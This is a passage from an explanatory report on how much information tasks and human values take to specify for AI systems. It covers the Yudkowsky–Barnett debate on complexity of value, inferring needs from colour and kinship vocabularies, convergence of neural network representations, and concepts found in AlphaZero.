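Below the threshold, natural language can take fewer bits than the formal language, because users don't have to specify details they don't care about. At or above it, the formal language takes no more bits, and usually fewer. For the ten things on the table, H(Y) is 20 bits. If R is 2 and Δ is 6, the threshold is 16. The user with the corks needs at least 14 bits of English, while listing every object's place takes 22. Someone who cared about every cork would need at least 26 bits of English.

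Specifying an image can take about as much text as a novel. There are 2^1,500,000 possible images of 250 by 250 pixels, so picking out an arbitrary one takes 300,000 characters at 5 bits per character. Wagner and colleagues also cite a study of the image generator Midjourney, in which users' prompts grew longer from one attempt to the next. Prompts such as "no extra fingers" state constraints that users had left implicit until the generator broke them.

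The lower bound can't be right as stated. If any output will do, σ is 0 and the user needn't say anything, yet the formula still requires Δ bits. The derivation is sound when the user wants one exact output, because Δ is then the number of extra bits needed to encode it. This shows that natural language does worse when σ is at its highest, provided R is smaller than Δ, but the exact threshold remains uncertain.

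The theorem also applies to fewer task languages than its wording suggests, because Wagner and colleagues use "formal language" to mean one in which the user writes the output itself, like program code or pixel values. PDDL is formal too, but a PDDL goal can list where the milk, plate, passport and core should be without mentioning a cork. Its user can leave out irrelevant details just as an English speaker does, but must still mention the passport and the bin unless someone has written the rule about them into the domain file.

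### What people leave unsaid

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people put into words when they ask for something. (A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements.) They showed 50 college students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 household tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting food by colour. The students worked out what the robot's user wanted and wrote what they would naturally say to another person to get the same thing done, producing 750 instructions in total.

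Xu and Wu broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked the instructions for information about each part.

| | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Parts mentioned in some form | 95% | 74% |
| Parts named outright | 89% | 27% |
| Separate instructions per event | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Three separate instructions, each covering one event, would have taken about 27 words. The students used fewer than 16, mostly by giving a rule instead of a list.

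Much of the information the students left out isn't about people. Someone who hears "put all the black objects in the bin" can find the black objects by looking, so the missing information is in the scene. But someone who hears "I want to clear the table" has to know which things count as clutter and where they belong. The students were more likely to state only the purpose when the task allowed it.

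Current robots are much better at working out which object an instruction refers to than which action it calls for. The model π0.5 completed 38% of 120 tasks when the instruction stated everything explicitly, 35% when the model had to identify objects from a description of the scene, and 23% when the instruction gave an intent instead of an action.

These figures probably understate how much people leave implicit. An instruction gets full marks if it names every action, object and destination, even if it omits that the mug should arrive intact or that the robot shouldn't knock over a lamp. Nobody has a list of such constraints to score against. The participants were also all aged 20 to 27, and they described tasks they had just watched someone else finish, which is easier than asking for something that doesn't exist yet.

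### Whether human values have a short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that the unstated part can be enormous. His 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" imagines a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, that makes a chosen outcome happen. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you add that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries, and ruling those out would leave other disasters. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

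Yudkowsky and others call the underlying claim "complexity of value". In this report's terms, what people value has a high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short program captures it. A related claim is that leaving out just one of those values can ruin the result. Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

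No measurement supports the first claim, and one would be hard to get because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. People can only find descriptions and try to shorten them, and the best known description may be much longer than necessary. For Goldbach's conjecture, it shrank from 139,000 bits to 270 in ten years. The argument for complexity therefore has to rest on the origins of values. People evolved many separate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and attachment to children, because each was useful. Natural selection didn't require these drives to follow from one principle, and culture has added more values.

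The human genome gives a rough upper limit on the information in the inherited part of human values. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it contains at most about 6 billion bits, and much of that concerns other things, such as how to build a liver. But the genome relies on development in the womb and during childhood to interpret it. Specifying human values to a machine without that interpreter might take far more bits.

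Wei Dai, a computer scientist who wrote for the same forum, accepted that values are complex but objected in 2010 to the inference that they must produce a complex outcome. He imagined an alien with all the values of an ordinary person plus a stronger wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. While the alien is unable to do this, it behaves much like anyone else. If a superintelligent AI were given the alien's values, the future would be very simple, even though those values are as complex as ours. Dai thought something similar might be true of people, because many of our values don't call for ever more resources, and one that does could end up dominating.

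A simple goal can also have a complicated result. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is a simple goal, but the proof could take 17 million lines of Lean. So we can't judge the length of a task's description from how complicated the result looks, or vice versa.

#### The argument over GPT-4

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that language models had made part of this debate out of date. As he read them, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had thought it was hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already close to being such a function, since anyone could describe a plan to it, including the plan with the gas main, and get a sensible verdict. His point was about people having a usable specification before superintelligence arrived. He did not accuse Yudkowsky and his colleagues of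 having predicted that advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said his arguments had always been about getting an AI to prefer what humans value, which is different from getting it to predict what they value. In 2024 he added a similar note to the 2007 essay. He wrote that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters because someone would have to get that much information into an AI's preferences.

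Barnett and Yudkowsky both have a point about description length. Barnett is right that the request has become short. "Don't do anything a decent person would object to" is now a usable instruction, just as `RiemannHypothesis` is a usable name. But training on an enormous amount of human writing put the other bits in the background, and Yudkowsky's claim was about the total, background included. They still disagree about whether a system that can give the right verdict can be made to act on it, including in situations unlike any in its training, and counting bits doesn't settle that.

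A short phrase about decent people would mean nothing to a domain-restricted AI, because its designers have deliberately left out the background knowledge that GPT-4 has.

### How much of this a bounded task inherits

A machine needs only the values that separate good outcomes from bad ones among those it could cause. The Outcome Pump can bring about anything physically possible and takes whichever route is likeliest, so it needs the whole of human morality. The line about wishes, read strictly, wrongly extends that requirement to every task. The robot in the kitchen can produce 2^20 outcomes, and human views on lying, music or the treatment of prisoners don't distinguish between any of them, so the robot can do without those views. The search for Goldbach counterexamples needs almost no values, as long as the machine can only compute and report.

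Yudkowsky seems to agree with the weaker version. He has favoured AI that carries out limited tasks over AI that pursues human values as a whole, partly because limited tasks should require less information about those values. In one of his test cases, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and do nothing else of consequence. The last requirement is difficult because a machine that could copy cells could also do a great deal of damage. To know which effects count, it would need either information about many human values or an impact measure that stands in for them, and such measures have weaknesses.

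A task can also need less information than the values behind it because getting an acceptable outcome takes fewer bits than describing which outcomes are acceptable. Suppose the 2^12 acceptable arrangements of the kitchen followed no pattern. Describing the whole set would take nearly 39,000 bits. But if the user and the robot share a list of all 2^20 arrangements in random order, the user can send the position of the first acceptable one, which will be about 256 entries down on average. That takes about 8 bits, however complicated the user's standards are, and the robot never learns those standards.

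However, someone who knows the standards has to read the candidates. A person can easily do this for 256 kitchens, but can't inspect enough designs for a nuclear reactor or recognise a dangerous one by looking. For the reactor, the user has to supply some of the standard itself, as written limits on radiation and temperature or as a listener who already knows what people would object to. A bounded task therefore includes a part of human values, and that part grows with the range of things the machine could do and with how much of the judging people leave to it.

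## Whether people's needs can be read off a vocabulary

A word such as "flawless" is worth including in a jeweller's dictionary only if customers often order flawless stones. If people build all their vocabularies this way, an observer should be able to infer from the words what their speakers need to talk about. Doing this successfully would be the most direct evidence that a task vocabulary contains a compressed description of human interests.

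Languages may categorise snow and ice differently partly because some communities need to talk about them more than others, according to an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. People who rarely see either can manage with one word for both. Researchers have made the most progress with colour, because they can show the same colours to people everywhere and have a good model of how similar those colours look to people.

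### How need moves the boundary between two words

According to the efficient-communication account of word meaning, languages divide up the world so that words tell listeners a lot without making the vocabulary too complicated. For example, a single word covering all colours would be simple but useless for telling them apart, while a separate word for each shade would be precise but hard to learn.

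Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby made this exact in 2018 with the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping what it tells you about something else. In the notation of Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, an efficient vocabulary minimises

```
I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)
```

- U is the thing the speaker is talking about, such as one colour chip out of 330.
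- M is what the speaker has in mind. Nobody perceives a colour exactly, so each meaning m is a probability distribution over chips, centred on the right one.
- W is the word the speaker uses. The naming rule q(w|m) gives the probability of using word w for meaning m, and it is what the minimisation adjusts.
- I(M;W) is the vocabulary's complexity, the average number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind.
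- I(W;U) is its accuracy, the average number of bits a listener gets from the word about the thing itself.
- β is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of accuracy is worth.

Communicative need is represented by p(m), the probability that a speaker has occasion to talk about m. Calculating either of the two information terms requires p(m), even though it isn't written in the formula.

Suppose a language has two words for four shades of green, numbered from light to dark. A speaker's meaning puts a probability of 0.9 on the right shade and splits the other 0.1 among its immediate neighbours. Let β be 5, which is higher than for real colour vocabularies but makes two words worthwhile in an example this small.

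| How often shades 1 to 4 come up | Boundary between the words | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | After shade 1 | 0.811 | 0.622 | −2.30 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | After shade 2 | 1.000 | 0.855 | −3.27 |
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | After shade 1 | 1.000 | 0.703 | −2.52 |
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | After shade 2 | 0.722 | 0.620 | −2.38 |

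When all four shades come up equally often, the best boundary is in the middle. When people mostly talk about the light shades, the best boundary moves to just after shade 1. A word covering both light shades would now be the right one 80% of the time, so hearing it would tell a listener little. (A boundary after shade 3 is never the best.)

Inferring the needs from the boundary is harder. If a community talks about the four shades 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the middle boundary still has the better score, −2.82 against −2.56. Someone who saw only that boundary couldn't tell this community from one that talks about all four shades equally often.

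### Colour words in 110 languages

For the World Color Survey, fieldworkers asked speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies, usually about 25 per language, to name each of 330 coloured chips. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) compared these vocabularies and that of American English with the best possible ones. All of them were close to the theoretical limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18, against 0.70 under an older version of the theory that measures complexity by counting colour terms.

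Because they had no record of how often people talked about each colour, they worked out which needs would let each vocabulary convey the most information, and averaged the answers over languages. All the languages therefore shared one need distribution, and only β varied between them. The optimal vocabularies still looked much like the real ones, including for languages left out of the averaging. This is good evidence for efficiency, but weaker evidence about needs, because the method finds the needs by assuming that people use their vocabularies efficiently.

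Language change also provides some evidence. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* compares colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, across four decades. The vocabulary changed but stayed close to the limit, which would have been unlikely if the categories had just drifted. Researchers have since applied the same method beyond colour, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications to pronouns, words like "this" and "that", and tense markers.

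### Needs or eyesight

In 2017 Edward Gibson and colleagues reported that languages let people communicate more precisely about warm colours than cool ones. They also found that objects in photographs tend to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds. They concluded that colour words reflect what people need to talk about.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested this with artificial vocabularies in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*. For each language, a program sorted 80 of the chips into about as many groups as the language had colour terms, using only how similar the chips look to human eyes. The resulting vocabularies were also more precise for warm colours, so that pattern could come from eyesight alone. But when the team inferred needs from both sets of vocabularies, the preference for warm colours was weaker in the real languages than in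 the artificial ones, and the two colours with the highest inferred need in the real languages were a light one and a dark one. The team took the difference as a sign of needs that eyesight doesn't explain.

A similar dispute concerns languages with one word for green and blue, which linguists call "grue" languages. One proposed cause is strong sunlight, which can yellow the lens of the eye over a lifetime. Critics replied that the brain corrects for a yellowed lens and that communicative need is a simpler explanation, and Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023) answered them. A language would lack separate words for the two colors under either explanation, so its vocabulary alone can't show which is right.

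### From best examples back to needs

Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, made the most thorough attempt to infer people's needs from their colour words. They used 130 languages, the 110 in the survey and 20 from an earlier study, and estimated needs for each language separately. They started from the chip that speakers chose as the best example of each word, such as the reddest red, rather than from the boundaries between words. They assumed that this chip lies at the average of all the colours people use the word for, weighted by how often people need to refer to each colour.

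Suppose a word covers shades 1, 2 and 3. If people needed to talk about the three equally often, the word's best example would be at 2. If people place it at 1.5 instead, they must talk about the low-numbered shades more. But different patterns of need give the same average of 1.5. For example, shades 1, 2 and 3 could account for 50%, 50% and 0% of the need, or for 75%, 0% and 25%. Twomey and colleagues choose the most even distribution that fits, which here is 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. This choice is cautious because it adds no more structure than the data require, but the data don't rule out the other distributions.

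Averaged over the languages, the inferred need for some colours was up to 36 times as high as for others. It was high for bright yellows and reds and low for browns and blue-green pastels. It was also higher for the colours of ripe fruit that monkeys and apes eat than for those of unripe fruit, though Twomey and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean people developed colour words to name fruit.

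They then used the inferred needs to predict how speakers would name all 330 chips, which the survey had recorded in a separate task. For 84% of the 110 survey languages, these predictions were significantly better than ones that assumed equal needs. This is the best evidence that information about need can be recovered from a vocabulary, because the naming data played no part in estimating the needs.

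The needs also varied a great deal between languages, and most of that variation has no known explanation. Two communities' needs were about 8% more similar if they lived in the same ecological region, and about 3% less similar for each tenfold increase in the distance between them. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference. These effects are so small that a community's inferred needs would be a poor guide to where it lived. Twomey and colleagues also had to assume that speakers use all the basic colour words of a language about equally often, and they suspect this assumption fails for some of the languages their method predicted badly.

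### Words for relatives

Kinship terms are a useful comparison because relatives, unlike colours, don't shade into each other. In 2012 Charles Kemp and Terry Regier looked at how 487 languages group 56 relatives, and compared these groupings with other possible ones, of which there are about 10^55.

They measured complexity by the number of rules needed to define all the terms. English needs 15, while Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States in which men and women use different words for their grandchildren, needs 24. They measured the cost of a vague term by the extra bits a listener needs to identify the person:

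```
cost = −log2( need for this relative / total need for everyone the term covers )
```

If people talk about both grandmothers equally often, a listener who hears "my grandmother" needs 1 more bit of information to know which one is meant. If 90% of mentions are of the mother's mother, the listener needs only 0.47 bits on average, so a separate word for each grandmother is less useful. Real kinship vocabularies were close to the best available trade-off between complexity and the amount of information listeners still need.

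But Kemp and Regier estimated people's needs from English and German texts, not from the kinship terms. They counted phrases like "my grandmother" and used the same figures for every language. Their result shows that kinship terms are efficient for people who talk about relatives as often as English and German writers do.

*Kinship and Human Thought* (Levinson, 2012) adds that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape these systems. For example, Crow-type systems, in which the word for "father" also covers the father's sister's son, are common in societies where clan membership passes through the mother. An anthropologist could therefore learn something about a society's clans from its kinship terms, and not only how often people talk about particular relatives. This is possible only because others have recorded both the terms and the clans of hundreds of societies.

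### Efficient words without human needs

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had pairs of neural networks invent colour words. One network saw a target colour and sent one of 1,024 possible words. The other had to use that word to pick the target from two colours. Their vocabularies ended up about as efficient and as simple as human ones, even though every colour was equally likely to be the target. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't show that a vocabulary's users had any particular interests. However, the networks received the colours as coordinates in a space designed to match human vision, so they started with information about human eyes.

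The experiment also varied the need for fine distinctions. When the second colour could be very similar to the target, the vocabularies tended to become more complex, even though the targets were still equally frequent. People may likewise need to distinguish similar things that they seldom discuss. Mushroom pickers, for example, may seldom talk about one deadly species but have a strong reason to name it separately. A fine distinction in a vocabulary is therefore not necessarily a sign of frequent talk.

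Language models can produce efficient colour words too. Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, two models from around the start of 2025, a sample of colours labelled at random with made-up words, and asked them to name all 330 colour chips. They taught each later round with a sample of the previous round's answers. Over the rounds, the vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of human languages. The made-up words prevented the models from reusing English terms, but both models had learned from a great deal of human writing about colour, so the experiment can't separate that influence from a general tendency of learners. It shows, however, that a vocabulary can come to look well adapted to conversation without being used for conversation.

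Other work suggests that people's needs for colours alone are too crude a measure. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models gave the same colour different names depending on the object, much as English speakers call hair "red" when they would call the same colour "orange" on a paint chip. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) examines how people choose a colour term in a particular situation.

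### Many efficient vocabularies, one set of needs

A single set of needs can also lead to very different vocabularies. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies and scored them all with the same need distribution. All were highly efficient, but 38% were unlike any language in the World Color Survey, and these were more efficient than the real languages. The researchers then started simulated speakers with such vocabularies. Each generation learned from the previous one and then communicated with each other, and the vocabularies became more like human ones. So the way people learn and pass on words explains part of what an observer might attribute to their needs.

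Vocabulary also depends on history. *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) argues that when a language gains a colour term, its existing terms bias which efficient arrangement it reaches next. Two communities with identical needs could therefore have different words because their ancestors did. Outside colour, human categories may not be especially efficient, and by the measure used in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), they appear less efficient than those of language models.

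Even a perfect inference would recover only how often people talk about things. People talk about both food and poison, and a high frequency doesn't show which one they want. An observer who knew exactly how often a community mentions each of 100 things would still need up to 100 more bits, one per thing, to know whether people seek or avoid it, and this is the information that anyone planning to act on people's behalf would need most.

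### Vocabularies that a few people wrote

Nobody seems to have tried to infer people's needs from the vocabulary of a task language, as Twomey and colleagues did for colour. Such an attempt would probably run into problems, partly because a task language may have had only a dozen designers, working to a deadline. A language like English has had millions of speakers, who could drop words they had no use for and invent ones they lacked.

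The nearest comparison may be the colour names in catalogues from manufacturers and artists' suppliers, which *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) treats as a natural source for studying how naming varies with context. Suppose a paint catalogue names sixty whites and eight reds. The efficient-communication account covers the possibility that customers often need to distinguish between whites, but not the possibility that the company simply found that a new name sells more white paint.

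The pressure towards simplicity is also different. A person has to learn and remember each word, but a computer can easily store another thousand names. Designers are limited instead by their own work, such as building a 3D model for every object. BDDL, the household robot language, has no activities involving live animals or other people because its simulator couldn't handle them. An observer who assumed that the vocabulary was efficient would wrongly conclude that its users live alone and have no pets.

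Inferring people's needs from a vocabulary also depends on a model of perception. For colour, the observer knows every colour people could have named and how similar any two of them look. Even for kinship, *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) finds it unclear how to represent people's cognitive limits. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the approach to names for artefacts, which are closer to what a household robot deals with. But it studied words that ordinary speakers use, and no one has mapped everything a robot's designers could have named but didn't.

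An observer with a human background could still guess from BDDL's word list that its users cook and bake, mostly by knowing what people do with things like cookie sheets. With a log of people's commands, the observer could count their needs directly, without assuming that anything was efficient.

A domain-restricted AI would lack the background and, if its designers were careful, the log as well. From the bare names, it could learn little more than how many there are. With the definitions, it could also learn which physical differences somebody thought worth marking, such as the difference between raw and cooked chicken. To infer from this how often people eat chicken, it would need a model of what people perceive and how they choose their words, which is the kind of model its designers meant to leave out.

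## Whether different learners form the same categories

If a designer uses the word "tree" in a task for a machine that knows little about people, the machine needs a category close enough to ours. The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which one learner could translate another's categories, but no evidence that real learners meet those conditions. Researchers have looked for that evidence by comparing neural networks with each other, with people's judgements and, in chess, with human theory.

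### Comparing nearest neighbours

The numbers inside two networks aren't directly comparable. A vision model might turn a photograph of a beagle into a list of 768 numbers, and a language model might turn its caption into a list of 4,096, with no match between positions in the two lists. Researchers therefore compare which items each network places close together. For example, they check whether both networks put the beagle near a poodle and far from a lorry.

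Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. To measure how similar two networks are, the researchers list each item's k nearest neighbours in each network, calculate the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, and average this over all items. If k is 10 and an item's two lists share three neighbours, that item scores 0.3.

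Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours, the items it treated as most similar, matched those of the vision models. The share of matching neighbours reached only 0.16, or fewer than two in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

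"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains the trend toward similar representations partly by the number of tasks a system must perform. Many internal arrangements are good enough for one task, but far fewer for a thousand. According to the paper, special-purpose systems may not follow the trend, because they may do well with shortcuts. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the world, but captions and pictures don't. It is hard to see, for example, how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

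### Two corrections from 2026

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that large networks can look alike for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Some measures of similarity give a positive score to two lists of random numbers, and the score rises with the lists' length. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

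They correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. A score counts only to the extent that it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. If that percentile is 0.2, a raw score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and a popular measure that compares the overall arrangement of items from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

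Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) questioned how much shared nearest neighbours reveal about whether two networks form the same categories. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours may simply be the only other vehicles. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same model of car, and the two lists stop overlapping. When the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the overlap score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

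The score for pictures and captions held steady when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, which is too many to test for much beyond broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues may also be agreement about broad categories.

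One of Koepke and colleagues' measurements fits this account less well. They took photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and correlated the distances between items in a vision model with those in a language model. For class averages, the correlation was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. For photographs within a single class, it was 77% to 85% of the vision models' level. By this measure, the fine structure doesn't match clearly worse than the coarse structure.

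Later work has not settled how far the agreement extends. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) finds that the centres of groups match better across pictures and text than the items within a group do. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds shared structure across whole collections as well as among neighbours, but less of it when the measure is stricter about distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but reports no consensus on what the networks converge to.

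Broad agreement may be enough for many tasks. A robot clearing the cars out of a yard needs the category of cars, but it doesn't matter which cars it treats as most alike.

### Translating without a dictionary

Someone with two unlabelled maps of the same coast can line them up by shape. Similarly, if two networks arrange texts in the same pattern, it should be possible to translate between them without examples of matching points. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some language models produce to represent a passage.

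The program vec2vec was trained on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages. It learned to convert embeddings from either model into a common form, and from that form into the other model's format. During training, a second network learned to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones, while vec2vec learned to make them harder to distinguish. Training also pushed vec2vec to recover the original embedding after converting it to the other format and back, and to keep the embeddings of passages that began close together close after conversion.

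Jha and colleagues tested the program on batches of 8,192 new passages. When it converted embeddings from a model called Granite into those of GTR, a model with a different underlying network, 99% of the results were closer to the correct GTR embedding than to any other. Without conversion, almost none were. Some other pairs were a much easier test. GTE and Stella are both based on a network called BERT, and their embeddings matched perfectly without conversion.

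The program had learned from passages related to Wikipedia, and it did worse elsewhere. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 100% for GTE and Stella down to 1% for GTR and a model called E5. With CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and captions, the share ranged from 72% to zero, even though the test used only text. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that success without paired examples depends on whether each pattern is distinctive enough to identify the match, since a symmetrical pattern can be matched in more than one way.

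### Robins, penguins and compression

Agreement between networks doesn't show that their categories are like ours. For *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues digitised three sets of psychological data from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. In these studies, people had rated how well items fitted categories such as "bird" and "furniture". The researchers then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group the embeddings of the same items from more than 40 language models.

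The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories. Size made little difference. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse at predicting which items people find typical. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding of "bird" was closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. This tests only how the embeddings are arranged, so a model that fails it might still answer "robin" if asked which bird is more typical.

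Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by adding its complexity to its spread. Complexity is the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight items in two categories of four, that is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4, or 1 bit. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The models' categories scored better than people's. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models compress more heavily, while people keep looser categories because these help them reason flexibly.

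That conclusion needs caution because the formula measures spread between embeddings, which k-means is designed to minimize within each group. The people who rated robins in the 1970s were not trying to minimize it, so their categories were at a disadvantage from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether human thought is efficient.

### Agreement that comes from people

The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that every network described so far in this section learned from text people wrote or pictures people chose to take.

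A camera dropped at random places on Earth would record mostly open sea, but people photograph dogs, cars, food and each other, usually in the middle of the frame, and then write captions about the same things. A network that learns from the photographs and another that learns from the captions will therefore both tend to acquire a category for dogs, even if many other groupings would have fit the world equally well. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect broad agreement from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues mention that AI researchers often try to build systems that think as people do, which could also push designs towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

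How closely a network's categories resemble human ones also depends partly on which distinctions it is trained to make. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares a vision model trained to sort images into only 8 classes with one trained to sort them much more finely. The coarse model matched people's judgements of similarity better in every category tested, from animals to tools.

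Human selection may explain why two networks both have a category for dogs and neither has one for kinds of gravel, but it doesn't explain why dogs resemble each other. People choose to photograph dogs, but that choice isn't why animals that bark also have four legs and a tail. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the networks' categories rest on real regularities, but much weaker evidence that a learner with different data would pick out the same ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that convergence between models doesn't establish that they have found a single underlying reality.

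The weaker point is the one that matters for a domain-restricted AI, because its designers would leave out most of the writing and photographs that the other networks share. The most useful evidence comes from learners that are at least partly free of this influence.

In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and colleagues reported that they had taught pigeons to peck at photographs containing trees, and that the birds also succeeded with photographs they had never seen. The pigeons learned without words, but people took the photographs and decided which pecks to reward. The experiment shows that a very different learner can acquire the category, but not that it would form it unprompted.

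Scientific models are closer to what a designer of domain-restricted AI would build. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues reported in 2025 that nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins represented chemical structures in similar ways, and that models of the forces between atoms became more alike as they improved. Data on atomic forces contain no captions, though people chose which substances to include in the training data. For structures very unlike those in training, however, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for AI that learns how actions change its surroundings.

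### What AlphaZero learned from playing itself

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for more than a hundred human chess concepts. For each concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, they calculated the concept's value in up to 100,000 positions. They then fitted a simple formula to predict this value from the activity in one layer of the network, and did the same for every layer and many stages of training.

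For many concepts, the formulas did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. The researchers also worked out which piece values best predicted AlphaZero's assessment of a position. After 128,000 steps, these had come close to the values that people teach beginners, such as nine pawns for a queen. Measures of king safety and how freely the pieces can move became important later than piece values.

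This is good evidence of convergence without human examples, but chess is a limited domain with rules that people invented. Those rules make a queen more powerful than a knight, so any strong player has to account for the difference. The researchers were also looking for human concepts, in positions from human games. When they used a method that didn't start from such concepts, most of the patterns it found in the later layers remained unexplained.

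Different training runs of AlphaZero don't always learn to prefer the same moves either. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two training runs ended with a preference of about 90% for one of these replies, and two others with preferences of 86% and 89% for the other. These are preferences between moves, so the four networks may still have had the same concepts.

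### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players lacked. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that were consistently stronger along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something.

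They kept only the concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. That version had to be poor at the relevant positions at first, then improve on unseen ones after studying examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the rest with grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games, and removed the 27.1% of them that weren't clearly more typical of AlphaZero.

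Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
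|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

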